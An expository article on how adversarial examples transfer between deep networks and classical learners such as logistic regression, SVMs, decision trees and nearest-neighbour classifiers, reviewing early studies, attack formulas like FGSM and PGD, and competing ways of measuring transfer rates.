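# Transfer of adversarial examples between deep networks and classical learners

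## Classical learners, deep networks and how transfer is measured

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, for example photographs into kinds of object, or e-mails into spam and ordinary mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier put it in the wrong class. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the practice to 2004, when researchers got past linear spam filters by editing the e-mails. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term about ten years later in work on deep neural networks, where changes that people could barely see were enough to cause errors.

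Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to mislead one model also misleads another trained separately for the same task. The attacker makes the examples on a surrogate model and then tries them on a target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses full knowledge of a model, including its weights, against that same model. A transfer attack doesn't require this knowledge of the target. An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one, called a substitute, on labels obtained by querying the target.

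Most research on transfer pairs one deep network with another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, and every target in their benchmark is a deep network, with or without a defence. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested five kinds of learner on one another's adversarial digits and named transfer between models produced by different learning methods cross-technique transfer. It matters for security because an attacker may not need to know the target model's type. It also matters for theory. Serban and colleagues take transfer as a sign that different algorithms arrive at similar decision boundaries, the sets of inputs at which a model's predicted class changes.

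### How each learner reaches a decision

All of these models take an input as a list of numbers, called features. A grey-scale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Most attacks use the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. Logistic regression and deep networks have such a gradient, and a linear support vector machine has a close equivalent. Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers have none that an attacker can use directly.

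Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, using learned weights, and turns it into a probability. With two classes, an S-shaped function maps the sum $w \cdot x + b$ to a value between 0 and 1. With more classes, each class $j$ has its own weights $w_j$, and the softmax formula gives it the probability $e^{w_j \cdot x} / \sum_l e^{w_l \cdot x}$. The boundary between two classes is flat, which makes it a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher ones. In the two-class case, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input points either along $w$ or directly against it, so the same perturbation works for every input of a class.

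A linear support vector machine (SVM) also computes $w \cdot x + b$, but outputs only the sign. Training places the hyperplane as far as possible from the nearest training examples. To classify ten digits, one can train ten SVMs, each separating one digit from the rest, and choose the digit with the highest score. Papernot and colleagues list the SVM as non-differentiable because its output label jumps from one value to another. But the score $w \cdot x + b$ is smooth, and their attack moves an input of class $k$ in the direction opposite to that class's weight vector: $x' = x - \varepsilon\, w_k / \lVert w_k \rVert$.

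A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, that lead from the root to a leaf with a class label. The output is constant within each leaf's region of input space, so the gradient is zero there and undefined at the thresholds. Papernot and colleagues therefore attack a tree by search. Their algorithm climbs from the input's leaf until it finds a neighbouring branch with a leaf of another class, then changes the features tested along the path to that leaf. It does not explicitly limit the size of the change, but in practice it altered only a tiny proportion of the features. A random forest trains many trees on random portions of the data and combines their predictions by vote. A boosted ensemble trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Both methods reduce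 the errors of a single tree, but their outputs are also piecewise constant, so the gradient is still useless for an attack.

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training step beyond storing the data. It finds the $k$ stored examples closest to a new input and returns their most common class; Papernot and colleagues set $k$ to 1. The output again changes in jumps, so to get a gradient they replaced the choice of the single closest example with a weighted vote. Each stored example $z$ counts in proportion to $e^{-\lVert z - x \rVert^2}$, where $x$ is the input, so the nearest examples dominate. The attacker differentiates this smoothed copy and tries the resulting adversarial example on the real classifier, which is already a small case of transfer.

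A deep network passes the input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. The last layer is usually the softmax formula given above, which makes the network a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. The network's decision boundary can bend, unlike a linear model's. The gradient takes little computation because backpropagation, a backward pass through the layers, gives it for every input feature at once.

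### The perturbation budget

Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to call it a dog. Studies therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make, and measure it with a norm. If $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$, the three norms that matter most here are L∞, the largest absolute change to any feature; L2, the Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$; and L1, the sum of absolute changes $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. Some image studies also count the altered pixels (L0).

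Different norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives a largest change of 0.25, a Euclidean length of 7 and a sum of absolute changes of 196. Turning four pixels from black to white gives 1, 2 and 4. The four-pixel change is therefore four times as large under the first norm but 49 times smaller under the third. This makes it hard to fairly compare an attack on a tree, which changes a few features, with a gradient attack on a network, which changes them all. A study that compares them has to choose a norm and accept that it will favour one kind of attack.

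### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the attack that most of the early transfer experiments use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct class and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the perturbation in the L∞ norm. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign.

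Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection, $\Pi$, sets any feature that a step carries more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. They argued from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone is likely to do much better. Without the random start, PGD is the iterated form of FGSM.

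For a linear model none of this repetition is necessary, and the arithmetic shows why tiny changes can do so much. Change the input by $\delta$ and the score $w \cdot x + b$ moves by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $w_i$, and then

$$\text{shift in score} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

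If each of $n$ features can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the score of a linear model whose weights have average absolute size $m$ can shift by up to $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of features even when the budget per feature stays fixed. For example, with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and a budget of 0.1 per pixel, each pixel contributes 0.01 and together they move the score by 7.84. If a logistic regression had assigned an input to its correct class with 95% probability (a score of about 3), this shift could reduce that probability to below 1%.

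FGSM makes exactly this change, so it is the best possible L∞ attack on two-class logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25, at which people still read the digits easily. For a deep network, FGSM is an approximation because it treats the loss as linear over the whole step. It still works well on many networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as evidence that networks also behave in a largely linear way.

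The same sum applies to transfer between two linear models. If the target's weights are $v$, an FGSM perturbation made on $w$ can move the target's score by $\varepsilon \sum_i v_i\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. If all weights have size 0.1 as before and the two models agree in sign on only 60% of the pixels, the shift is a fifth of the maximum, about 1.57. Because the shift adds up over many pixels, even this modest agreement is enough to overturn many of the target's less confident predictions.

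### Five answers to one question

The transfer rate is roughly the share of examples made on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Studies calculate it by different rules, which can give very different results. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images, after which the surrogate misclassifies 400 and the target misclassifies 300. Before the perturbation, the target already gave 120 of those 300 the same wrong labels, and it classified the remaining 880 of the 1,000 images correctly. Of its 180 new errors, 150 are on images that the surrogate also misclassifies.

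| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target's errors, out of all perturbed images | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Target's changed predictions, out of all perturbed images | 180 / 1,000 | 18% |
| Target's new errors, out of images it had right before | 180 / 880 | 20.5% |
| Target's new errors among images that fool the surrogate | 150 / 400 | 37.5% |
| Target's error rate divided by the surrogate's | 30% / 40% | 75% |

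Wang, Ge and colleagues use the first rule. It is simple, but it counts mistakes that the target makes anyway as successes of the attack, so a model that misclassifies one ordinary image in five starts at about 20% before any attack. This is a minor problem when both models are accurate networks, but a larger one when the target is a classical learner with low accuracy on clean data. Papernot and colleagues formally define transfer by the second rule, as a count of changed predictions, but the percentages in their comparison of learners follow the first.

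*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses the third rule, counting only images that the target originally classified correctly, so that targets of different accuracy are easier to compare. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on whether the original input must have been classified correctly for the altered one to count as an adversarial example.

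*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the fourth rule the "fooling rate" and presents it as the most popular. This rule leaves out examples that failed on the surrogate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also defines transfer as a conditional probability, arguing that a joint probability also depends on the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack. The fooling rate still depends on whether "fooled" includes old errors. If it does, and 60 of the 120 old errors are among the 400 examples that fooled the surrogate, then 210 of the 400 count and the rate is 52.5%.

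The fifth is the "transferability score" from Zhao and Stamm (2021), *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, a study of networks that detect edited photographs. The score compares two totals that may count different images, and it can exceed 1 when the surrogate is harder to fool than the target.

### What has to stand beside the rate

A low transfer rate may mean that the two models have little in common or that the attack was weak. The attack's white-box success rate on the surrogate distinguishes these cases. Zhao and Stamm's iterated attack succeeded on 87% of images on average against the networks it was made for, and on none against networks with the same design and training data but a different list of classes. Since the attack was strong on its own networks, the zero is a real failure to transfer.

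White-box success, the rate at which an attack fools the model it was built on, also affects how to interpret a high transfer rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing each pixel by at most 16/255, and tested them on another network, VGG-16. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. At least 54 of the 1,000 test images therefore misled VGG-16 but not ResNet-50. The iterated version fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, probably because its many steps fit peculiarities of ResNet-50.

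The target's white-box success rate also helps in interpreting transfer results. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that transferred examples succeed less often than a white-box attack on the same target; if they succeed more often, the white-box attack is probably at fault. This can happen with trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, where the white-box attack depends on a search or a smoothed copy of the model. When their targets differ in robustness, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, divide the transfer rate by the target's white-box rate, so that a model that is hard to fool by any means is not mistaken for one that resists transfer in particular.

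Errors can also come from damage to the image that has nothing to do with the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a perturbation of 16/255 may damage the image enough to lower the accuracy of many models that share no weakness, and they use 4/255 for their main test. A noise control checks for this directly by applying random changes of the same size as the attack to the same images. In the linear example above, 784 changes of 0.1 with random signs typically move the score by about 0.28 in either direction, while the attack moves it by 7.84. Noise of that size should therefore have little effect on a linear model's accuracy. If accuracy does hold up under the noise, the attack's direction caused the errors. Noise is less certain to be harmless to a tree, because a single feature crossing a threshold can send an input to a different leaf regardless of the other features.

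In the example of the 1,000 images, suppose random noise of equal size causes 160 new errors on the target. The surrogate's gradient then accounts for perhaps 20 of the 180 errors that followed the attack, and nearly all of the 18% comes from distortion. If noise causes only 10 new errors, almost all of the 18% is transfer. Carlini and colleagues also recommend random noise, but for another purpose and with 10,000 or more draws per image. Keeping the most harmful of 10,000 draws is a search for adversarial examples, so it is itself an attack. A control for transfer uses one draw per image, or averages the results over several, and counts errors by the same rule as the attack.

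## The first tests: simple classifiers given a deep network's adversarial images

Researchers had used surrogate models in attacks before anyone tried a deep network's adversarial images on a simpler model. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first presented in 2013) tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector that represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. Because removing content can corrupt a PDF, the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker knew the detector's features and type of classifier, but not its weights or training data. The attacker labelled 100 files by querying the detector, trained a surrogate on them and followed the surrogate's gradient to choose which keywords to add. With full knowledge, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost any malicious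 file past a linear SVM. Attacks using the surrogate succeeded nearly as often, although the target had been trained on five times as many files.

Biggio and colleagues attacked linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries and neural networks with one hidden layer, but the attacker's surrogate was always the same type of model as the target, so the experiment did not test cross-technique transfer. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it the first experiment to show transfer at all, and describe it as training the same algorithm on different data.

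### Linear classifiers in the 2013 table

The earliest figures for transfer between linear classifiers and multi-layer networks come from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained six models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Three were softmax classifiers on the raw pixels, or multi-class logistic regressions. These differed only in $\lambda$, the strength of a penalty on squared weights that keeps the weights small. The other three were networks, all tiny by today's standards. Two had two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The third was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with 400 hidden units and a softmax classifier on top.

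For each image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $l$, the attack looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the model answer $l$, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised

$$c\,|r| + L(x + r,\ l)$$

with a general-purpose numerical optimiser (L-BFGS), searching for a value of $c$ at which the model did answer $l$. They measured distortion as the root of the mean squared change per pixel. On a digit of 784 pixels, a distortion of 0.062 is a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

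They then gave each model's adversarial examples to the other five and counted every error, including those the model would have made on the unaltered images. The table below gives their results, with one column for each target model and each model's error on the unaltered training images in the last row.

| Examples made on | Distortion | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 0.01 | Linear, λ = 1 | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder |
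|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Network, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Network, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
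| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Unaltered images | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Adversarial examples made on the two sigmoid networks clearly transferred to only one of the three linear classifiers. They caused 28.9% and 38.2% errors on the model with the lightest penalty, which misclassified 6.7% of ordinary images. The error of the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ rose from 10% to about 14%, and that of the model with $\lambda = 1$ stayed near its usual 21%. Differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance. Noise of 0.1 appears to have lowered the error of the lightly penalised model from 6.7% to 5.0%, which would make sense if Szegedy and colleagues tested the examples on a small sample of images.

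In the other direction, from linear model to network, the baseline is cleaner because the two sigmoid networks made no errors on the unaltered images. Examples from the linear model with $\lambda = 0.01$ had a distortion of 0.1 and fooled the networks on 35.9% and 27.3% of images, while noise of the same size fooled neither network on any image. Examples from the linear model with the heaviest penalty had a distortion of 0.14 and fooled the networks on 48.1% and 47% of images, while noise of 0.3 caused errors on no more than 5%. This is good evidence of cross-technique transfer.

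The order reverses, however, at about equal distortion. At a distortion of around 0.06, the networks' examples caused 29% to 38% errors on the lightly penalised linear model, while that model's examples caused only 2% to 4% on the networks. Part of the gap is probably because the linear model already misclassifies some digits, so others must lie close to its boundary.

The attack also stops as soon as the surrogate fails, so the surrogate determines the size of the change. Heavier penalties went with larger distortions, so differences in transfer in the table could come from either the direction of the change or its size. Another experiment in the same study suggests how much size matters. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes on the same 30,000 digits and found that examples made on one fooled the other 26.2% of the time. When they enlarged the same changes from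 a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 98%. For a network trained on the other 30,000 digits, it rose from 5.9% to 43%. Noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused fewer than 3% errors on any of these networks. They did not enlarge the changes in the examples transferred between linear models and networks, so the 2% to 4% may understate how far those models share weaknesses.

Szegedy and colleagues did not comment on the difference between linear and deep models. They treated the six as models with different settings and concluded that adversarial examples tend to stay hard to classify when the settings change. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of the input space, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image, as there is a rational number near every real number.

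### Choosing the same wrong class

Goodfellow and colleagues objected that pockets would not explain why different models give an adversarial image the same wrong label. To find out how often they do, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. They gave the examples to a shallow softmax classifier and to a shallow radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which scores an input by its closeness to a learned centre. For a class with centre $\mu$, the RBF network computes

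$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\left((x - \mu)^\top \beta\, (x - \mu)\right)$$

where the matrix $\beta$ makes the exponent more negative as $x$ moves away from $\mu$. A linear model grows more confident the further an input moves in the right direction, but an RBF network is confident only near its centres.

| Measure | Softmax classifier | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the deep network's wrong class, out of all examples that fooled the deep network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
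| Chose that class, out of examples that both models misclassified | 84.6% | 54.3% |
| Implied share of the deep network's errors that the shallow model also got wrong | 64.5% | 29.5% |

Goodfellow and colleagues reported the first two rows, and the third is calculated from them. A shallow model that picks the deep network's wrong class is also wrong, so dividing the first row by the second gives the share of examples that fooled both. About two thirds of the images that fooled the deep network also fooled the softmax classifier, and fewer than a third fooled the RBF network. Both figures include images that the shallow models would misclassify even without the perturbation, and Goodfellow and colleagues don't report how often that happens. They also don't state the perturbation budget for this test, although their other FGSM tests on MNIST used 0.25.

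### The case for near-linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these results to the almost linear units that designers choose because they make networks easier to train. Rectified and maxout units are piecewise linear, and even sigmoid networks spend most of their training in the nearly linear part of the curve. Many small changes to the input should therefore add up in a deep network much as they do in a linear model.

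They argued that transfer depends more on the direction of a perturbation than on the exact point it reaches. The perturbation needs only to be long enough and to have a positive dot product with the gradient of the target's loss. They checked this by moving an image of a 4 step by step along the FGSM direction. The network's ten class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and its wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

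Explaining why models agree on the wrong class required a further hypothesis, that all networks trained by current methods resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data because learning generalises. If two networks resemble it, a perturbation that pushes one network's prediction from 3 towards 7 will push the other's the same way.

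The RBF network agreed with the deep network's mistakes much less often than the softmax classifier did, as the hypothesis predicts for a model that is not linear in its input. Training on the same digits therefore does not by itself explain the softmax classifier's higher agreement. The RBF network's 54.3% was still well above the 11% expected from choosing at random among the nine wrong classes. It also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network itself has a strong linear component.

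Some of this agreement may have a simpler cause. Some digits look alike, so models with quite different weights may still confuse the same pairs. A model may also give some wrong answers more often than others. When a maxout network in the same study labelled random noise, 45.3% of its false positives were 5s and none were 8s. Two models that each gave the same class 45.3% of the time, but otherwise had nothing in common, would still agree at least 20% of the time. Without a measure of how often the models agree on ordinary mistakes, it's unclear how much of the 84.6% comes from similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

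The 2014 test did not compare the models' weights or gradients directly. Later researchers measured gradient alignment and the distances between decision boundaries, which give more direct evidence about the hypothesis. The 2014 test also used only one dataset and measured transfer in only one direction, from the deep network to the shallow models.

The RBF network's low rate of shared errors does not show that it was robust. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an RBF network with FGSM, the network misclassified 55.4% of the digits, although its confidence in those mistakes averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They called RBF networks "naturally immune" only in the sense that the networks lose confidence when fooled. Researchers in malware detection had already been misled by a similar case. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their strongest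 attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past an SVM with an RBF kernel, whose score depends on distances to training examples. Šrndić and Laskov credited the SVM's nonlinearity, but the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and gradient attacks on the nonlinear model later succeeded.

### Objections from linear models themselves

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the linear explanation. The shift that a perturbation causes in a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but the score itself grows in proportion. They trained linear SVMs to tell threes from sevens at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, enlarging the images by interpolation. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the models misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 at the small size and 31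 at the large one, about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Interpolation adds pixels but no detail, so the result may not hold for larger photographs that also contain more detail.

Linear models can also have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image from the black class across the boundary therefore meant turning its right half grey and then white, at which point it really belonged to the other class.

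Their third objection is the most relevant to transfer. On MNIST, a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s has weights that look like the average 3 minus the average 7, so its perturbations are visible and move a digit some way towards the other class. The perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs look like fine random noise. If the perturbations differ in this way, the agreement that Goodfellow and colleagues found on digits might not extend to photographs. But the comparison changes both the dataset and the model, and Tanay and Griffin did not test transfer between the two kinds of model.

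In their own account, adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data. A classifier can tilt its boundary along directions in which the training images hardly vary without losing much accuracy, and small changes along those directions are then enough to cross it. A heavy weight penalty prevents this tilting and brings a linear model close to one that simply assigns each input to the nearest class average. The 2013 table fits this account in one respect, since the linear model with the lightest penalty has the smallest distortion of the linear models, 0.062. The account might also explain why that model's examples rarely fooled the networks, as a tilt fitted to minor quirks of the data need not recur in another model, but the examples' smaller distortion explains this equally well.

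In their 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser found that Tanay and Griffin had too little empirical evidence to refute the linear explanation, and concluded that linearity is not sufficient to explain adversarial examples but still plays an important part, because attacks that rely on it, such as FGSM, are very successful.

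## Five kinds of learner tried on each other's adversarial digits

The debate over linearity drew on tests of linear classifiers, an RBF network and small deep networks, but not decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues tested both, along with logistic regression, a linear SVM and a deep network, using each of the five as surrogate and as target. They hypothesised that adversarial examples transfer strongly between models of the same kind and between models of different kinds.

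All the models learned to classify MNIST digits. The network was small, with four convolutional layers, which pass the same small filters over every part of the image, followed by two rectified linear layers of 100 units each and a softmax layer. The logistic regression was a softmax classifier on the raw pixels. Papernot and colleagues trained the SVM and the tree with scikit-learn, a standard software library, and don't report settings such as the tree's depth. The nearest-neighbour classifier returned the label of the closest training image.

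The first experiment measured transfer between models of the same kind. The 50,000 training images were split into five sets of 10,000, and one model of each kind was trained on each set, making 25 models in all. Each model was used to generate adversarial versions of the 10,000 test images, which the other four models of its kind then classified. The second experiment measured transfer between kinds, using one model of each kind trained on all 50,000 images.

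### An attack for each learner

Papernot and colleagues attacked the network and the logistic regression with FGSM. For softmax regression on an image $x$ of class $y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_y$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$ and $w_j$ is that class's weight vector. When the model is fairly sure of its answer, the largest terms come from the classes it considers next most likely. The attack therefore pushes the image away from its own class and towards its nearest rivals.

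The attack on the SVM moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ against the correct class's weight vector $w_k$, which lowers that class's score by $\varepsilon \lVert w_k \rVert$ without targeting any particular other class. The formula moves the input along the vector, although Papernot and colleagues twice describe the step as orthogonal to it, which would leave the score unchanged. Unlike FGSM, the attack changes pixels by different amounts, in proportion to the size of their weights.

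For the nearest-neighbour classifier they used FGSM on the smoothed copy, whose weighted vote has a simple gradient. Let $m$ be the weighted average of all the stored images and $m_y$ the weighted average of those with the correct label. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_x L = 2\,(m - m_y)$$

The attack brightens a pixel if it is brighter in the weighted average of all the neighbours than in the weighted average of those with the correct label, and darkens it if the reverse is true. The weights fall steeply with distance, so a few nearby images determine the direction.

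The attack on the tree is the search for a neighbouring leaf, which changes only the pixels tested on the way there.

In the experiment on models of the same kind, Papernot and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ until nearly every example fooled the model it was made on, whereas in the experiment across kinds, they adjusted $\varepsilon$ to make the average change about equal for all the attacks that have such a setting.

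| Examples made on | Attack | ε, same kind | ε, across kinds | Average change, across kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | FGSM | 0.3 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Logistic regression | FGSM | 0.3 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | FGSM on the smoothed copy | 0.3 | 0.25 | about the same |
| Linear SVM | Step against the weight vector | 1.5 | 5 | 11.5% |
| Decision tree | Search for a neighbouring leaf | none | none | 1.05% |

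Papernot and colleagues report the average change as a percentage, using an L1 measure. If this is the mean change per pixel, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 should give 25%, since it moves every pixel by 0.25. The reported figure is 11.5%, less than half of that, probably because they clipped pixel values to the range from black to white, though they don't mention doing so. Most of an MNIST image is black, and clipping would undo any darkening of those pixels.

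On this reading, each of the four matched attacks changed a digit by a total of about 90 units of brightness, where one unit turns a pixel from black to white. For the tree, the total was about 8. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, lists a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that differ by a total of only 19.9, and random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel that adds up to 116 without changing what a person reads. A matched attack therefore changed a digit by more than four times the difference between that 7 and 9, but spread the change so thinly that the digit stayed legible.

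### Transfer between models of the same kind

Logistic regression was the most vulnerable learner in this experiment. When Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples on one logistic regression and tested them on another trained on different images, more than 94% transferred. Between neural networks, the lowest transfer rate was 49%. They report that SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted somewhat better, because examples fooled the model they were made on much more often than the other four models of the same kind.

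Adversarial examples transfer between logistic regressions because the models learn similar weights, and the weights determine the perturbation. Goodfellow shows that two such models, trained on different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s, have weights that look much alike. This fits his earlier argument, with Shlens and Szegedy, that a linear classifier learns about the same weights from any large sample of the same data.

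The SVM's greater resistance is harder to interpret because the SVM, like logistic regression, is a linear model. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the wide margin sought in SVM training may protect it, but the attacks also differed in size. The SVM's examples moved a Euclidean distance of 1.5, whereas FGSM with a budget of 0.3 moves an image by up to 8.4, or by roughly 5.7 if clipping removes as much of the change as it seems to have done in the other experiment. The perturbations made on the logistic regressions were therefore around four times as long. Longer perturbations generally transfer better, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they enlarged theirs, so the SVM might have looked as vulnerable as logistic regression under an attack of equal length.

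Papernot and colleagues tentatively attribute the resistance of trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers to their lack of a gradient. This could explain why such models are hard to attack directly, but not why they would have a low transfer rate, because a transfer attack doesn't need the target's gradient.

### The matrix across kinds

For transfer across kinds, Papernot and colleagues arranged the results as a matrix with five rows and six columns. Each row stands for the model on which they made the examples, and each column for the model that tried to read them. The sixth column is an ensemble in which the five models vote. It returns the most common answer, or the lowest digit if all five disagree. It has no row because they had no attack designed for an ensemble. These are the rates that they single out:

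| Examples made on | Target | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Ensemble | 44.14%, the highest rate for the ensemble |
| Each of the five in turn | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Each of the five in turn | Deep network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

Logistic regression was the better source of the two gradient-trained models. Its examples fooled every target except the network itself more often than the network's did. Given this result, Papernot and colleagues went on to use logistic regression as a substitute in attacks on commercial services. They also describe the SVM's examples as transferring strongly.

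The tree was the most vulnerable target, and even the least effective source fooled it on almost half of the images. The network was the most resistant. Papernot and colleagues also count the nearest-neighbour classifier as resistant, and logistic regression, the SVM and the ensemble as considerably more vulnerable. The network computes gradients and the nearest-neighbour classifier only compares distances, yet both resisted, so having a gradient doesn't separate the resistant targets from the vulnerable ones.

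The ranges show that adversarial examples transferred more often from the network to the tree than the other way. Examples made on the network fooled the tree at least 47.20% of the time, while those made on the tree fooled the network at most 38.27% of the time. The true gap is probably much wider, because the 0.82% at the bottom of the network's range most likely comes from the tree's examples, which had very small perturbations.

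Papernot and colleagues found decision trees to be the most vulnerable target for adversarial examples made on other kinds of learner, although trees resisted examples made on other trees better than logistic regressions resisted each other's. These directions are easy to confuse. Oprea (2021), in *Special Topics in Security and Privacy*, slides for a university course, lists as a limitation of the work that adversarial examples "do not transfer to decision trees". Topcuoglu and Lunsford (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 6*, their notes on the same class, also credit the tree with some resistance because it is not linear.

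In their 2020 survey, Serban and colleagues correctly describe linear models, SVMs, trees and ensembles as more vulnerable to one another's examples than deep networks are, and they call deep networks somewhat resilient.

### Why the ensemble held up better than the SVM and the tree

On examples from logistic regression, the ensemble was wrong on 44.14% of images, a higher error rate than the network ever had but much lower than those of the SVM (91.43%) and the tree (87.42%). The SVM and the tree must both have been wrong on at least 78.85% of the images, so the ensemble gave the right answer on at least a third of the images even though these two of its five members were wrong.

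The logistic regression was the model under attack, so it was presumably wrong on most of those images too. Only the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier were left to vote for the correct digit. Two votes can win only if the three wrong models don't all choose the same wrong digit, so they must often have chosen different ones.

Models of different kinds can misclassify the same adversarial digit without choosing the same wrong class. This qualifies a 2014 result from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a shallow softmax classifier chose the deep network's wrong class for 84.6% of the images that both misclassified. The matrix counts any error as a success, so it can't show how often the wrong answers matched. Papernot and colleagues take the 44.14% as a sign that the ensemble is not resilient, which is a fair but limited reading. The test was lenient on voting as a defence because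 two of the ensemble's five members were the most resistant learners in the study. It was also harsh, because the attacker always had full knowledge of one member.

### A weak attack on the network

The 38.27% at the top of the network's range is the rate at which the network misclassified examples made on the network itself. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 therefore failed to fool the network on the other 61.73% of images, which affects how to read both the network's row and its column.

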